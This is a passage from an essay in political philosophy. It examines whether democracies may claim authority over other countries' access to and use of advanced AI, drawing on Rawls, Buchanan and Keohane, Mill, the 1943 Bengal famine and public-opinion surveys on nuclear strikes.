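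Ten years later, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) extended the principle from colonies to states in general. It gives every state "an inalienable right to choose its political, economic, social and cultural systems" and says that no state or group of states may intervene in another's affairs "for any reason whatever". It also obliges states to co-operate regardless of differences in their political systems, a duty that is hard to reconcile with the view that a state's regime determines its standing.

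The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied the principle to a democracy in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had mined Nicaraguan ports and armed the contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government. The US Congress had found that this government was taking steps towards a communist dictatorship. The judges held that even if Congress was right, this could not justify the American actions. They could not contemplate a new right to intervene against a state because it had "opted for some particular ideology or political system". They accepted that Nicaragua was not free to violate human rights, but held that force was not the appropriate way to protect them, and that mining ports and training rebels could not count as humanitarian work.

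International law does not protect a state from every kind of pressure. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo broke a treaty between the two countries, but not the general rule against intervention. A refusal to sell chips would therefore probably not count as intervention in itself. But the General Assembly's 1970 declaration forbids economic measures that coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights, and a coalition that offered chips in exchange for political support would come much closer to doing that. Such declarations do not bind states as treaties do, and strong states can ignore even the Court. The United States withdrew from the case before judgment and later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

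### Governments that do not speak for their people

In 1960 the Assembly gave the right to peoples, and in 1970 it also gave states the right to choose their systems. It is hard to see how a state has chosen its system when a general has imposed it by force.

The American political theorist Michael Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, defended a strong presumption against sending in foreign armies. He cared more about the political community that usually underlies a state than about the state itself, and he saw that community as a kind of contract across generations. He thought outsiders should presume that even an oppressive government "fits" its people, unless it carries out massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion.

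David Luban, in *The Romance of the Nation State*, replied that this picture was a myth because it passed over class conflict, violence and repression. He argued that a government may come to fit its people only as the sole of a boot comes to fit a face. He thought people's basic rights to security and subsistence could justify breaching a state's sovereignty. He objected that Walzer's idea of sovereignty ignored whether a government was legitimate and so, in Miller's (2006) summary, gave the most oppressive state the same standing as any other. Stilz partly agrees. She presumes a fit only where people can form and express their opinions freely.

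The philosopher Michael Blake makes a similar objection to John Rawls's view that liberal peoples should, on principle, tolerate some undemocratic states. Blake thinks liberals owe respect to persons, wherever they live, and that a government that denies its people an equal say cannot claim that respect on their behalf. He still sees strong reasons for restraint, but they concern what intervention does to people and whether it works.

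Luban and Blake are right that an autocrat cannot invoke self-determination for himself, but it does not follow that outsiders may decide for his subjects. If a man takes his wife's ballot and fills it in, a neighbour who catches him should give it back to her rather than fill it in himself, even if the neighbour would vote more wisely than the husband.

Under this answer, outsiders can still take in refugees, publish what a tyrant censors, refuse to sell him surveillance equipment and, on Walzer's own terms, stop a massacre. None of this requires them to settle the country's affairs. They may sometimes have to govern for a while, as the western Allies did in Germany after 1945, but the Allies justified that by a war Germany had started, and West Germans elected a parliament in 1949. The harder case is a police state so well automated that its people can never regain the vote. It would be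 little comfort to them that no foreigner had taken it. This is a reason to keep the tools of repression from such a government, but it doesn't give a coalition any special competence to decide how the country should use AI in its schools, hospitals and factories.

China's government makes this argument on its own behalf. According to Common Dreams (2026), President Xi Jinping told this year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI governance should rest on four principles, including inclusion through "learning among civilizations" and solidarity through multilateral governance. His Global Civilization Initiative of 2023 calls for equality among civilizations, but his party does not let Chinese citizens vote it out in a free election.

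An argument can be good even when a hypocrite uses it, and slaveholders signed the American declaration that all men are created equal. But the Chinese government's use of this argument shows why the wording matters. Saying that civilizations are equal rejects Lorimer's ranking but keeps his habit of treating hundreds of millions of people as one thing with one character. Someone then has to speak for the civilization, and in China the Communist Party does. If it is people who are equal, the argument also counts against the Party, which describes itself as the vanguard of the Chinese people and claims to rule because it understands what the nation needs. This is the expert/boss fallacy at home. The Party cannot accept Estlund's argument against its own rule, as anyone who uses it against Washington must.

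### When the harm crosses borders

Self-determination is easiest to defend when a people's choices mainly affect its own members. Choices about advanced AI will often affect other countries too, because a system that helps someone design a virus can lead to deaths on another continent.

Jordan Ryan (2026), a former United Nations official, took this up in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* a few days after Amodei published his June plan. Ryan welcomed the proposal that governments should test frontier models and block the dangerous ones, but he objected to leaving the international side to a closed group of states. He argued that the rules have to reach everyone because an AI-designed pathogen would also infect people outside the group. He thinks a closed group will struggle to get inspectors into the places where the danger is, including rival countries, and to give the people expected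 to comply some part in shaping the rules. Ryan pointed out that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only once, as recipients of benefits, although many have hospitals with little spare capacity and weak defences against cyberattack.

Ryan's model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which uses international inspectors and was meant for rivals as well as friends. The treaty is better evidence that rivals can agree on inspections than that the resulting rules will be fair. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member, and India has refused to join for that reason. Still, nearly every other country joined, and none of the five got this privilege for being a democracy.

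Ryan also thought Amodei should have made the counter-argument that some dangers are very hard to inspect for. States spent years negotiating a way to verify the ban on biological weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. Ryan concluded that work on AI verification should begin early, through a UN process that gives the most exposed countries a central role in setting testing standards. His example also counts against relying on a coalition of democracies, because such a coalition would depend most on the United States, the state that rejected the draft.

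Ryan's principle of participation needs a limit. It is right to stop a poisoner even if he had no hand in writing the law against poisoning. Self-determination likewise cannot completely protect a state that puts outsiders at risk, because a government that lets a careless laboratory release a dangerous system is itself deciding for foreigners who have no vote.

In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, the philosopher David Lefkowitz (2016) argues that if people in different countries can treat one another justly by keeping their activities from harming each other, they may choose whether to share rules. If they cannot avoid affecting each other's basic interests, justice requires them to submit to common rules. Lefkowitz thought that few matters had reached the point of requiring common rules. He counted the bans on aggressive war and intervention, and rules about responsibility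 for cross-border pollution, among the rules that already bind everyone.

A pollution case shows how such a rule can work without a ranking. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States set up a joint tribunal, which held in 1941 that no state may use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It ordered Canada to pay damages and set limits on the smelter's emissions. The ruling restricted Canada's freedom to run its own industry, but nobody had to show that the United States was better governed.

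By Lefkowitz's test, AI systems that could help cause a pandemic probably need common rules, but most uses of AI within a country do not. Repression at home is a grave wrong and a matter for human rights, but using AI for it does not in itself create a risk to foreigners. Amodei's coalition would deal with both cross-border risks and domestic uses under one set of membership conditions. The safety rules also have to apply to every country. American companies build most of the strongest models, so Vietnam currently has more reason to demand a say over laboratories in California than Californians have to demand one over laboratories in Vietnam.

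Philosophers disagree about how large a say each country should have. Valentini has argued in other work that people should have a say in proportion to what they have at stake, which would support Ryan's wish to give the most exposed countries a central place. Lefkowitz doubts that stakes differ as much as they seem to. Bangladesh will suffer from climate change sooner than Britain, but he thinks that over the long run both have about the same interest in where the world sets the limit. If an AI catastrophe could reach everyone, countries also have similar stakes in AI, which points to an equal say. Neither a proportional say nor an equal one gives a country extra weight for holding elections.

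The remaining difficulty is a state that takes no part and refuses to comply. Estlund's work gives some support for binding it anyway. Consent is sometimes void, as when you hand your car to a man who threatens to kill you, and Estlund argues that refusal can be void too. Suppose a plane has crashed and a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured. He refuses, but because it is wrong to refuse, he is under her authority anyway. A government that turned inspectors away from a laboratory working on dangerous systems might be in the same position.

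This is a real concession to people who want to set rules for others, but it depends on the danger and on the fairness of what is asked, and it would bind the United States as readily as China. It would not cover a demand that a country support the spread of democracy in return for chips, because a government may reasonably refuse it. Ypi also holds that even a wrongful refusal does not entitle the other side to compel agreement, though people keep their right to defend themselves. But no existing body could decide whether an AI rule was fair or a danger real, so a state that felt threatened would be the judge in its own case.

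## The case for a limited claim with outside checks

Some writers agree that governing well gives nobody a right to decide for others, but still think a state's institutions should carry some weight when a danger is real and no impartial body will act. They would let democracies use narrow powers over other states, under checks that outsiders control. John Rawls worked out which undemocratic governments a democracy must respect. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed giving a coalition of democracies a power over war, but advised against it seven years later.

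### Decency instead of democracy

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) asked how a just liberal democracy should treat countries unlike itself. He sorted societies into five kinds.

| Kind of society | What distinguishes it | How liberal democracies should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal peoples | Constitutional democracy | As equals |
| Decent peoples | Not liberal, but peaceful, respectful of basic human rights, and ruled by people who genuinely consult the population | As equals |
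| Benevolent absolutisms | Respect for human rights, but no real part for the people in political decisions | Not as full members, though they may defend themselves |
| Burdened societies | History or poverty makes decent institutions very hard to sustain | With help to build such institutions |
| Outlaw states | Aggression abroad or violation of human rights at home | With pressure, and in grave cases force |

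A country can therefore be undemocratic and still be entitled to equal treatment. Rawls's example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country where only Muslims may hold the highest offices and the rulers make the final decisions. But the rulers seek no territory, people of other faiths worship freely and may command troops, and every subject belongs to a group that the rulers must consult. Officials must give dissenters a reasoned reply, and Rawls imagines that dissent has already led to important reforms for women. He called Kazanistan decent rather than just, and held that liberal democracies may not use military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make it change.

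Rawls rejected an inference that many liberals find natural, that because undemocratic societies fail to treat people as free and equal, they are always fit targets for some kind of sanction. He thought this assumed what it had to prove, because how a country treats its own members is a separate matter from how it treats other countries. Denying a people respect needs strong reasons, since it causes lasting bitterness, and Kazanistan supplies none of the usual ones. He was nearly as wary of rewards, and thought a liberal government should not pay other countries to become more liberal, though private citizens may raise money for that purpose. A coalition that followed Rawls could not offer chips to Kazanistan in return for elections.

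Rawls was much harder on outlaw states. He counted states as outlaws if they violated a short list of human rights, including freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience, and the safety of ethnic groups from mass murder. He wanted other societies to expose abuses publicly and, because he expected criticism alone to fail, to back it with "the firm denial of economic and other assistance". Democracies can be outlaw states too. When a liberal society fights for wealth or empire, he wrote, "it becomes an outlaw state".

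There may be no real country like Kazanistan. Rawls defended it only as something we can imagine, and he conceded that if history showed undemocratic regimes to be nearly always oppressive, "the case for liberal democracy is made". If no such country exists, his line will in practice fall about where a line at democracy would. Some of his language is also uncomfortably close to James Lorimer's. A footnote advises treating "advanced civilizations" differently from "primitive societies". However, the case Rawls discusses there is a society that enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of them in its temples, and one can object to that without a scale of civilization.

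The bigger gap is that he left the judging to the societies at the top of his own list. He suggested they form a common forum, perhaps within the United Nations, to agree on policy towards the rest, but described no procedure for finding out whether they were wrong.

### From a coalition of democracies to a contract

Buchanan and Keohane tried to design such a procedure for the most dangerous decision of all. In 2002 the Bush administration announced that the United States would act against threats "before they are fully formed". This is preventive force, an attack meant to stop a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. On the usual reading of international law it needs the approval of the UN Security Council. Buchanan and Keohane thought a permanent member's veto could block justified action, and that a state which did get approval never had to answer for being wrong. In *The Preventive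 Use of Force* (2004) they proposed this sequence:

1. A state that wants to strike signs a contract with a diverse group of other states, in which it accepts an impartial evaluation afterwards.
2. It puts its evidence to the Security Council.
3. After the action, the impartial body checks whether the state's claims were accurate and its force proportionate.
4. If the action was unjustified, the state pays a penalty. If it was justified, the states that opposed it face penalties instead, such as paying for reconstruction.
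5. If the Council blocks the action, the state may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own checks before and after.

They also considered how to enforce the penalties. A strong state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so it could place assets with a third party in advance, as the settlement of the American hostage crisis with Iran required in 1981. The Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the evaluation as procedural, so that the veto would not apply.

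In this scheme, being a democracy entitles a state to sit on a body that hears a kind of appeal, but not to attack anyone. Critics thought even this limited right went too far, for several reasons.

Steven Lee objected in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) that a preventive attack punishes a state for aggression that is only expected. Anyone defending the attack has to explain how the target could already be liable, and Lee thought Buchanan and Keohane had not. They replied in *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), maintaining that the right institutional process could justify such force. Lee seems to have the better argument. A good process makes us more likely to be right about what a state is planning, but it cannot make the state guilty of aggression it may still decide against.

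Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, collected the later objections. David Luban feared that a general permission for preventive war would license too many wars. Richard Tuck doubted that the checks could bind anyone unless the body running them came close to being a world sovereign. Peter Sutch, like Christian Reus-Smit before him, objected that the coalition gave some states special rights to govern. Banta added an objection about the harm that follows a war. He imagined that the 2003 invasion of Iraq had gone through such a procedure, and concluded that the procedure would not have reduced the damage of the occupation enough to make the war proportionate.

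The legal philosopher Matthew Lister argued in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?* (2011) that a state considering preventive war has incentives to get the answer wrong and will be reluctant to share all it knows. Consulting more governments would not necessarily help, since groups can also reason badly. This objection applies almost unchanged to AI, because the best evidence about a rival's AI programme is likely to be secret.

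By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had themselves turned against the coalition. They still thought established liberal democracies were relatively reliable judges, because of their commitment to human rights, free press and habits of political protest. They also denied that the Security Council was the only body that could ever legitimately authorize force, given its inaction during the Rwandan genocide. So they considered the coalition in its most careful form, which would act only after the Council had failed to, warn the Council first, respond only to massive violations of basic rights, and submit to review before and after.

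They took seriously the worry that members would pursue their own interests under cover of humanitarian concern, or discount the costs to foreigners, who cannot vote against them. Review could reduce that danger. What it could not change was how the excluded states would see the coalition, even if its decisions were good. Buchanan and Keohane separated having a right to rule from being widely believed to have one, and argued that an international body usually cannot work well unless its right to rule is widely believed in. They expected three kinds of harm from a coalition that China, Russia and many weaker states regarded as illegitimate:

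- Those states would refuse practical help, such as the use of their airspace, and press their allies to refuse it.
- Fear of the coalition would strengthen militant nationalism in them and might drive them into new alliances.
- Democracies and autocracies would find it harder to work together on trade, financial stability and climate change.

One existing plan for a "concert of democracies" increased the risks, because its draft treaty forbade members to use force against each other but left them free to use it against everyone else. Buchanan and Keohane concluded that somewhat better decisions were not worth these risks. They also feared that opponents would denounce the coalition as imperialist, and that the backlash could weaken the growing agreement that governments have a responsibility to protect people from mass atrocities.

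Intervening armies need the cooperation of neighbours, but a coalition of a few chip suppliers can withhold chips even if the rest of the world disapproves. The reasoning about intervention therefore counts less against withholding chips than against setting safety rules, which work only if countries outside the coalition let inspectors in.

Buchanan and Keohane proposed "precommitment regimes" in place of the coalition. A fragile democracy would sign a contract with democracies of its choosing, authorizing them to intervene on its territory if, for example, soldiers overthrew the elected government and the Security Council did nothing. The government would sign as the agent of its people, so coup leaders could not cancel the contract, but a legitimate government could cancel it at any time. Nine of the Council's fifteen members could also void it, and no member could veto that decision.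 Only violence could activate the contract. A claim that an elected government was slowly turning authoritarian would not be enough, because outsiders could not judge such claims reliably. They thought the arrangement would be most useful in Africa, which had 67 constitutional changes of leadership between 1960 and 2005. Attempted military coups followed between 21% and 31% of those changes within four years.

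Aidan Hehir, in *A Response to "Precommitment Regimes for Intervention"* (2011), agreed with dropping the coalition but found the replacement weak, because nearly all the mass atrocities since the Cold War took place in undemocratic states, which could not sign a precommitment. The African Union's members had already given it the power to intervene against atrocities, but it lacked the will to use that power. Hehir added that the Security Council might have good reasons for staying out, and asked who would decide that its inaction was indefensible.

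His first objection is very damaging if the aim is to rescue the victims of the worst governments, but the narrowness is an advantage when the question is who may decide for whom. Being a democracy qualified a state to judge others under the 2004 proposal, whereas under the 2011 proposal it qualified a state to bind itself, because an elected government could plausibly sign on its people's behalf. The guarantors' authority to intervene would then come from the people in whose territory they acted.

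### Which powers over AI this supports

If the limited view is right, democratic institutions do very different amounts of work for the five powers that "control" over AI can mean.

| Power | What being a democracy adds | What else the power needs |
|---|---|---|
| Staying ahead | A reason for outsiders to prefer this leader | Little, since any state may build and defend itself |
| Withholding | A reason to doubt the promises of a buyer whom nobody at home can check | Evidence of danger or abuse |
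| Setting terms | Very little | The agreement of those who must obey, or a danger that crosses borders |
| Limiting other governments | Very little | Grave violations of human rights, and a judge outside the coalition |
| Governing others | Nothing | An emergency, an impartial authority and an early end |

Withholding is the hardest of these to classify. Suppose a coalition of democracies controls the supply of advanced chips, and three countries ask to buy the same number.

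The first buyer is an autocracy that is joining its camera networks, phone records and payment data into one system so that its police can find critics before they organise. The coalition refuses to sell it chips, mainly because of what it is doing, and ought to refuse an elected government that ordered the same system for the same purpose. The buyer's regime type adds two reasons to refuse. No court or opposition party is likely to switch the system off later, and a promise to use the chips only in hospitals is hard to trust when nobody in the country can hold the government to it.

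Rawls would clearly support the refusal if the police used the system to persecute a religious or ethnic minority. If they only watched everyone, his short list of rights would not obviously cover it, which looks like a defect in the list. The country's hospital patients have done nothing wrong, and the coalition's reason for refusing the chips does not apply to medical AI that it can supply from computers it runs itself.

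The second buyer is a monarchy that wants the chips for schools and desalination plants. Its king threatens nobody, and his subjects worship, travel and complain without fear. The country would fail any test based on elections. If the king consults his people, it resembles Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined example of a decent society that is not a democracy. If he does not, it is what Rawls called a benevolent absolutism, but Rawls still held that a government's respect for human rights is enough to rule out economic sanctions against it.

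Whether a refusal to sell chips counts as a sanction depends on its purpose. If the coalition refuses until the king holds elections, it is using the chips to make a people change its ways, which is what Rawls meant by a sanction. If it refuses because smugglers move chips through the king's ports to the autocracy next door, it is responding to a danger that inspectors could remove and that a democracy with careless customs officers would pose just as much. Regime type still matters somewhat, because the king's heir may be cruel and nobody will be able to vote him out. But that is a reason to rent the monarchy computing power that the coalition can later cut off, and hardly a reason to sell it nothing.

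The third buyer is a democracy whose parliament has debated and rejected the coalition's rules. Both sides hold elections, so regime type gives the coalition no claim over this country, and its case depends on which rule the parliament rejected. If the parliament refused to let anyone test models that could help design a pathogen, the danger to people elsewhere justifies withholding the chips needed to build such models. If it refused to join the coalition's campaign for democracy abroad, the coalition may still decline to sell, as owners generally may, but it is then only bargaining. If the coalition turned this democracy away but sold to the monarchy, which had accepted every rule, it would be ranking countries by obedience.

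The three governments' answers also carry different weight as consent. The parliament's refusal represents its citizens about as well as any government's decision can. The king's signature is weaker evidence of what his subjects want, and the autocrat's is almost no evidence at all. A coalition that cares about democracy therefore has most reason to defer to the buyer that refused.

Amodei's plan of June 2026 partly treats the cases this way. Its ban on AI-powered repression is a test of conduct, which the monarchy could pass. But the plan combines the ban with testing rules, economic cooperation and mutual defence in a single package. The third buyer might accept the ban and object only to the defence commitments, and the plan does not specify what that buyer could still buy.

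### What would separate this from a civilizing mission

The right to rule that Mill defended was also conditional, but nobody outside Britain could enforce the conditions. The limited claim is different only if outsiders can enforce its conditions. Five conditions would mostly make that possible, and Buchanan and Keohane's work suggests a version of most of them.

1. **Prior consent.** A country agrees before any dispute that the coalition may cut off its chips if, say, inspectors find them in a police surveillance centre, and it can withdraw from the agreement later. Lister warned that strong states can extort "consent" from weak ones. Buchanan and Keohane came close to inviting this when they suggested that other states could make signing a contract the price of recognising a new country or admitting it to a trade agreement. Consent counts for much more if the country can live with the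 consequences of refusing.

2. **A voice for outsiders.** One of Rawls's eight principles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* lists them, is that peoples "are parties to the agreements that bind them". Being heard is less than this. *For a Federation of Democracies* (2009), an essay calling for a federation to replace the Security Council, would give decent undemocratic states a right to consultation but no vote on most issues. That is roughly what the rulers of Kazanistan give their own subjects. A coalition of democracies that only consulted outsiders would be governing them, at best, as a decent hierarchy.

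3. **Independent review.** A body that the coalition does not control examines the evidence before a refusal, or soon after if the matter is urgent, and later reports whether the danger was real. If it was not, the country receives compensation from money that the coalition set aside in advance. Some evidence will be secret, so the reviewers need access to it even when the public cannot have it.

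4. **An end date.** A refusal lapses after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless the reviewers renew it. The coalition then has to keep making its case. The League's mandates had no such date.

5. **Rules that bind the coalition.** Members accept the same inspections and the same limits on surveillance as their customers, and lose their own access to chips if they break them. The draft treaty for a concert of democracies, which protected members from the force it let them use on others, shows what to avoid.

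The coalition could still make wrong decisions under these conditions, but the people affected could contest its decisions and sometimes reverse them, which nobody in Oude or Syria could do.

### Will powerful states accept them?

One objection is that the states whose power most needs checking can refuse the checks. Buchanan wanted to keep states with recent serious human rights violations out of decisions on preventive war, and Lister replied that this would exclude nearly every state likely to take part, including the United States. The U.S. government would especially dislike the last two conditions, because a government that regards its lead in AI as a matter of survival will not want foreign reviewers to decide when its export controls expire.

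According to Banta, Buchanan answered that states that want to use force need credibility and allies, while weaker states want to restrain them, so both have a reason to accept the bargain. Banta thought this might seem farcical, but the notes to *The Preventive Use of Force* contain some evidence for Buchanan's answer. The Security Council approved the Gulf War of 1991, and other countries paid about 80% of its cost. It did not approve the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and nine months later the United States was paying over 80% of the cost. These are only two wars, and they differed in many other ways, but they suggest that acting without outside approval can be expensive.

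The United States also cannot control the chip supply alone. It needs, among others, the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines. The Dutch government could make independent review a condition of denying those machines to third countries. This leverage may not last. If Amodei is right that a lead in AI could bring overwhelming military power within a few years, the leading state will need its allies less as the lead grows. Allies who want checks would have to insist on them now, while the coalition is still forming.

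If the strongest states refuse these conditions, that does not show that the conditions are too strict. A company's refusal to open its books does not show that audits are unreasonable, and investors may see it as a reason for distrust. A state that rejects review would keep the rights that every state has to build its own systems, defend itself and turn down customers, but being a democracy would not entitle it to act for others.

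A government can adopt some of the checks without anyone else's agreement. For example, any government that controls chip exports could publish its reasons for each refusal and set a date when the refusal expires, and it could still issue a new refusal after that.

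## Whether accountability at home protects people abroad

Outside checks on a coalition of democracies would matter less if its own voters already protected foreigners. An elected government that mistreats people abroad still has to face reporters, judges and the next election, and defenders of democratic leadership tend to assume that these restrain it abroad much as they do at home. Mill rejected that assumption, even though he thought Britain treated foreigners more conscientiously than any other nation did.

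### Mill on answering to another country's voters

In 1858, after a great rebellion in northern India, Parliament ended the East India Company's rule and put India under a cabinet minister. Many people saw this as an obvious improvement, since the minister would answer to Parliament. Mill, in *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, the eighteenth chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, called it about the worst way to govern a dependency. His argument goes roughly like this:

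1. A free government is better than a despotism because it answers to the people it governs. A minister who governs Indians and answers to the English does not, and so, in Mill's words, "the last is despotism". The English public behind him is simply a despot with many heads.
2. If Indians can only have a despot, they are better off with one who knows something about them. English voters know almost nothing about India, and a government could mismanage it to almost any extent without their noticing.
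3. English voters also don't feel the results. Mill asked his readers to imagine how England would fare if its people knew and cared as little about their own affairs as they did about India's.
4. When voters do take an interest, somebody has usually drawn them in. English settlers have friends and newspapers at home, so "the settlers, not the natives, have the ear of the public".
5. Responsibility to the governed is therefore the best security for good government, but responsibility to anyone else is "as likely to produce evil as good".

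The point about settlers is the most damaging because it implies that accountability at home can make things worse for people abroad. Mill's example was the Spanish crown, which sincerely tried to protect the native peoples of South America from Spanish colonists. He doubted that it would have tried if it had answered to Spanish opinion, since the public would have sided with its fellow Christians. He thought sympathy for people in India could also be misdirected, because deposed princes and great landlords could find advocates in London, while the peasants they had exploited could not.

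Mill's one concession was that it was useful for Parliament to question acts of the Indian government. Officials then had to defend themselves in public, and one or two listeners might know enough to judge them, even if everyone else's opinion was worthless.

Mill wanted a permanent body of trained officials to govern India, with Parliament able only to inspect and veto. This was more or less the East India Company, where he had worked for 35 years and for which he had drafted a petition against its being abolished. He claimed that such a body would have no duty except to the governed. But nobody in India could remove its officials either, and Mill wrote that foreign administrators misread the people they govern and are apt to trust the servile ones. His objection to the minister applies equally to the Company. An Indian reader could have accepted all five steps of Mill's argument and concluded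 instead that Indians should govern India.

But his diagnosis doesn't depend on his remedy. It rests on claims about what voters know, what they feel and whom they listen to, and the next century's history provides evidence about all three.

### Bengal in 1943

Sen observed that independent democracies with a free press avoid famine. In *Does Democracy Avert Famine?*, Massing (2003) quotes his explanation that democratic governments have a strong reason to prevent catastrophes because they have to win elections and face public criticism. That incentive does not protect people who cannot vote in those elections.

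Some critics think Sen's claim is too strong even when applied to a government's own voters. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, used the famine of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar as a counter-example, and people also starved under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's universal claim may therefore be false, but it is still plausible that elected governments with a free press usually prevent mass starvation among their own citizens. The comparison with Bengal depends only on this milder claim.

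Britain governed India through a viceroy and a secretary of state who answered to Parliament. During the Second World War, the British cabinet ran a rationing system that kept people in Britain fed. Under the same cabinet, a famine in Bengal killed as many as three million people, according to The New York Review of Books.

Bengal had an elected government of its own, which complicates the comparison. From 1937, the provinces of British India had ministries that answered to elected assemblies, though only about one person in seven could vote. Bengal's ministry was responsible for the province's food supply but did not control the army, the currency or imports. In March 1943, as the price of rice soared, the British governor forced out its chief minister. The war cabinet in London controlled shipping and sent far less grain than officials in India asked for.

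People still argue about who and what caused the famine. The official inquiry blamed hoarders, and also accused Bengal's politicians and officials of incompetence. Sen argued that the harvest had not fallen enough to cause a famine by itself, and that rice had become too expensive for labourers. A letter to The New York Review of Books replied that a crop disease had been exceptionally severe in late 1942. Newsinger, in *The Famished Raj*, complains that Sen blames the lack of a functioning democracy but does not discuss particular politicians, and thinks Churchill and others effectively sabotaged relief. These disputes matter less here because a government could have relieved the hunger whether food was scarce or merely unaffordable, and the one in London had much less to fear from voters if it did not.

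British voters removed Churchill's government in 1945, and his secretary of state for India lost his seat, but the campaign was mostly about housing, jobs and welfare in Britain. If a government loses an election for other reasons after a famine abroad, its successors don't learn whether voters would punish them for such a famine.

Sen contrasts the Bengal famine of 1943 with independent India, which has had no famine on that scale. The contrast is suggestive, but the war and the Raj ended within two years of each other, so peace as well as self-rule could explain the difference. Still, the government that ruled Bengal answered to Britain's elected parliament, and that did not save the people who starved.

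### When publicity worked

The Bengal famine also provides one of the best-documented cases of accountability at home helping people abroad. *Hidden Histories* (Puri, 2024) describes the role of Ian Stephens, editor of The Statesman, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta. Wartime rules limited what the press could report. In August 1943 Stephens printed photographs of people dying in the city's streets, and in October he attacked the government in editorials. Puri credits him with letting the world know what was happening and perhaps saving many thousands of lives.

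In Sen's account, reported in Eastern Eye's *Amartya Sen reveals the 1943 Bengal famine still haunts him*, Parliament then had to discuss the famine, and British newspapers demanded an end to it. Within weeks the government set up official famine relief for the first time. By that point the famine had lasted nine months and more than a million people had died. Hunger and the epidemics that followed it kept killing people well into 1944.

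Mill's concession allowed for this kind of help. Most British voters never had to learn much about Bengal, because it was enough for the facts to come out and for some members of Parliament and editors to act on them. But Mill's point about who gets heard also holds. Indian students at Cambridge were debating the famine well before The Times of London mentioned it, and it took a British editor of a British-owned newspaper to make Parliament act.

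British campaigners had achieved something similar during the South African War of 1899–1902. The army put Boer families (Afrikaans-speaking whites) into camps, where about 28,000 people died, most of them children. Emily Hobhouse, a welfare campaigner, visited the camps and published a report in 1901. The opposition took up the cause, the government sent a commission of women to inspect, and over the following months the death rate fell steeply. The army also held Black Africans in separate camps, which the commission did not visit, and at least 14,000 people died there.

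The press, Parliament and private campaigners did restrain British conduct abroad, but they did so late and for the victims whom someone in Britain had chosen to write about.

### How much voters mind

Stephens and Hobhouse could count on the public to object once it knew. Objecting is harder when saving foreigners would mean the deaths of one's own soldiers, and survey researchers have tried to measure how many people would still object.

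In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave a representative sample of Americans an invented news story modelled on the choice President Truman faced over Japan. As Preble (2017) describes the story in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can invade, which will probably kill 20,000 more, or bomb a large Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. The type of bomb varied between groups of participants.

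*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* restates the main results: 56% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to the invasion, and 67% preferred conventional bombing that would kill the same number. Most people preferred the invasion to a nuclear strike that would kill two million, but according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), 60% would still have approved if the president had ordered that strike. People can approve of a decision they would not have preferred, but their approval is probably what matters to a president who worries about voters.

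One version also offered a deal that would end the war and let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure without political power. Even then, 40.3% chose the nuclear strike and 41.1% chose the deal, so saving American soldiers cannot have been everyone's reason for choosing the strike.

A large majority of those who favoured nuclear weapons also said that the Iranian people bore some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government. This is awkward for those who defend ranking nations by democracy, because they say that they judge governments and never peoples.

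Carpenter and Montgomery, in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), thought the survey had forced its result by offering only two options, so they ran a modified version, which UMass Amherst describes. When people could answer freely, most rejected both the invasion and the bombing, and wanted negotiation, withdrawal or strikes on military targets. More than 80% agreed that civilians should never be targeted. People first asked to think about law and ethics were much less likely to approve of bombing the city. *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019) adds that human rights groups and generals would cite the Geneva Conventions in a real crisis, so support would be lower than in a survey that never mentions them.

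This is a good criticism and changes how one should read the original result. Americans hold the norm against killing civilians, but how far they act on it depends on someone raising it at the right moment. As Montgomery put it, "norms matter when they are invoked". Foreign victims cannot easily invoke the norm themselves, so their safety depends on how freely others can speak for them.

Americans are not unusual in their willingness to support nuclear strikes. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) compared public opinion in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians, the British were the least willing, and the French and Americans were about equal. In every country, a majority or close to it would support using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than conventional ones, though support fell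 as expected civilian deaths rose.

The newest experiment puts overall support lower. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear (2026)* reports fourteen versions of the Iran story, which 2,957 American adults answered in autumn 2024. About 70% of all choices were for continuing the ground war. The participants were paid volunteers, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, so it would be risky to conclude that Americans have softened since 2015. The pattern within the experiment is more informative:

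| American soldiers at risk in the ground war | Prefer a nuclear strike killing 100,000 | Prefer a nuclear strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Story gives no number | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Support rose with the number of Americans in danger, and until that number reached 8,000, it barely mattered whether 100,000 or two million Iranians would die. Support also depended on which options people saw. Among those who had at first seen only the larger strike, support for some kind of nuclear attack rose from 27.6% to 40% once the researchers also offered the smaller one. Officials could therefore shift opinion by choosing which options to present, without lying.

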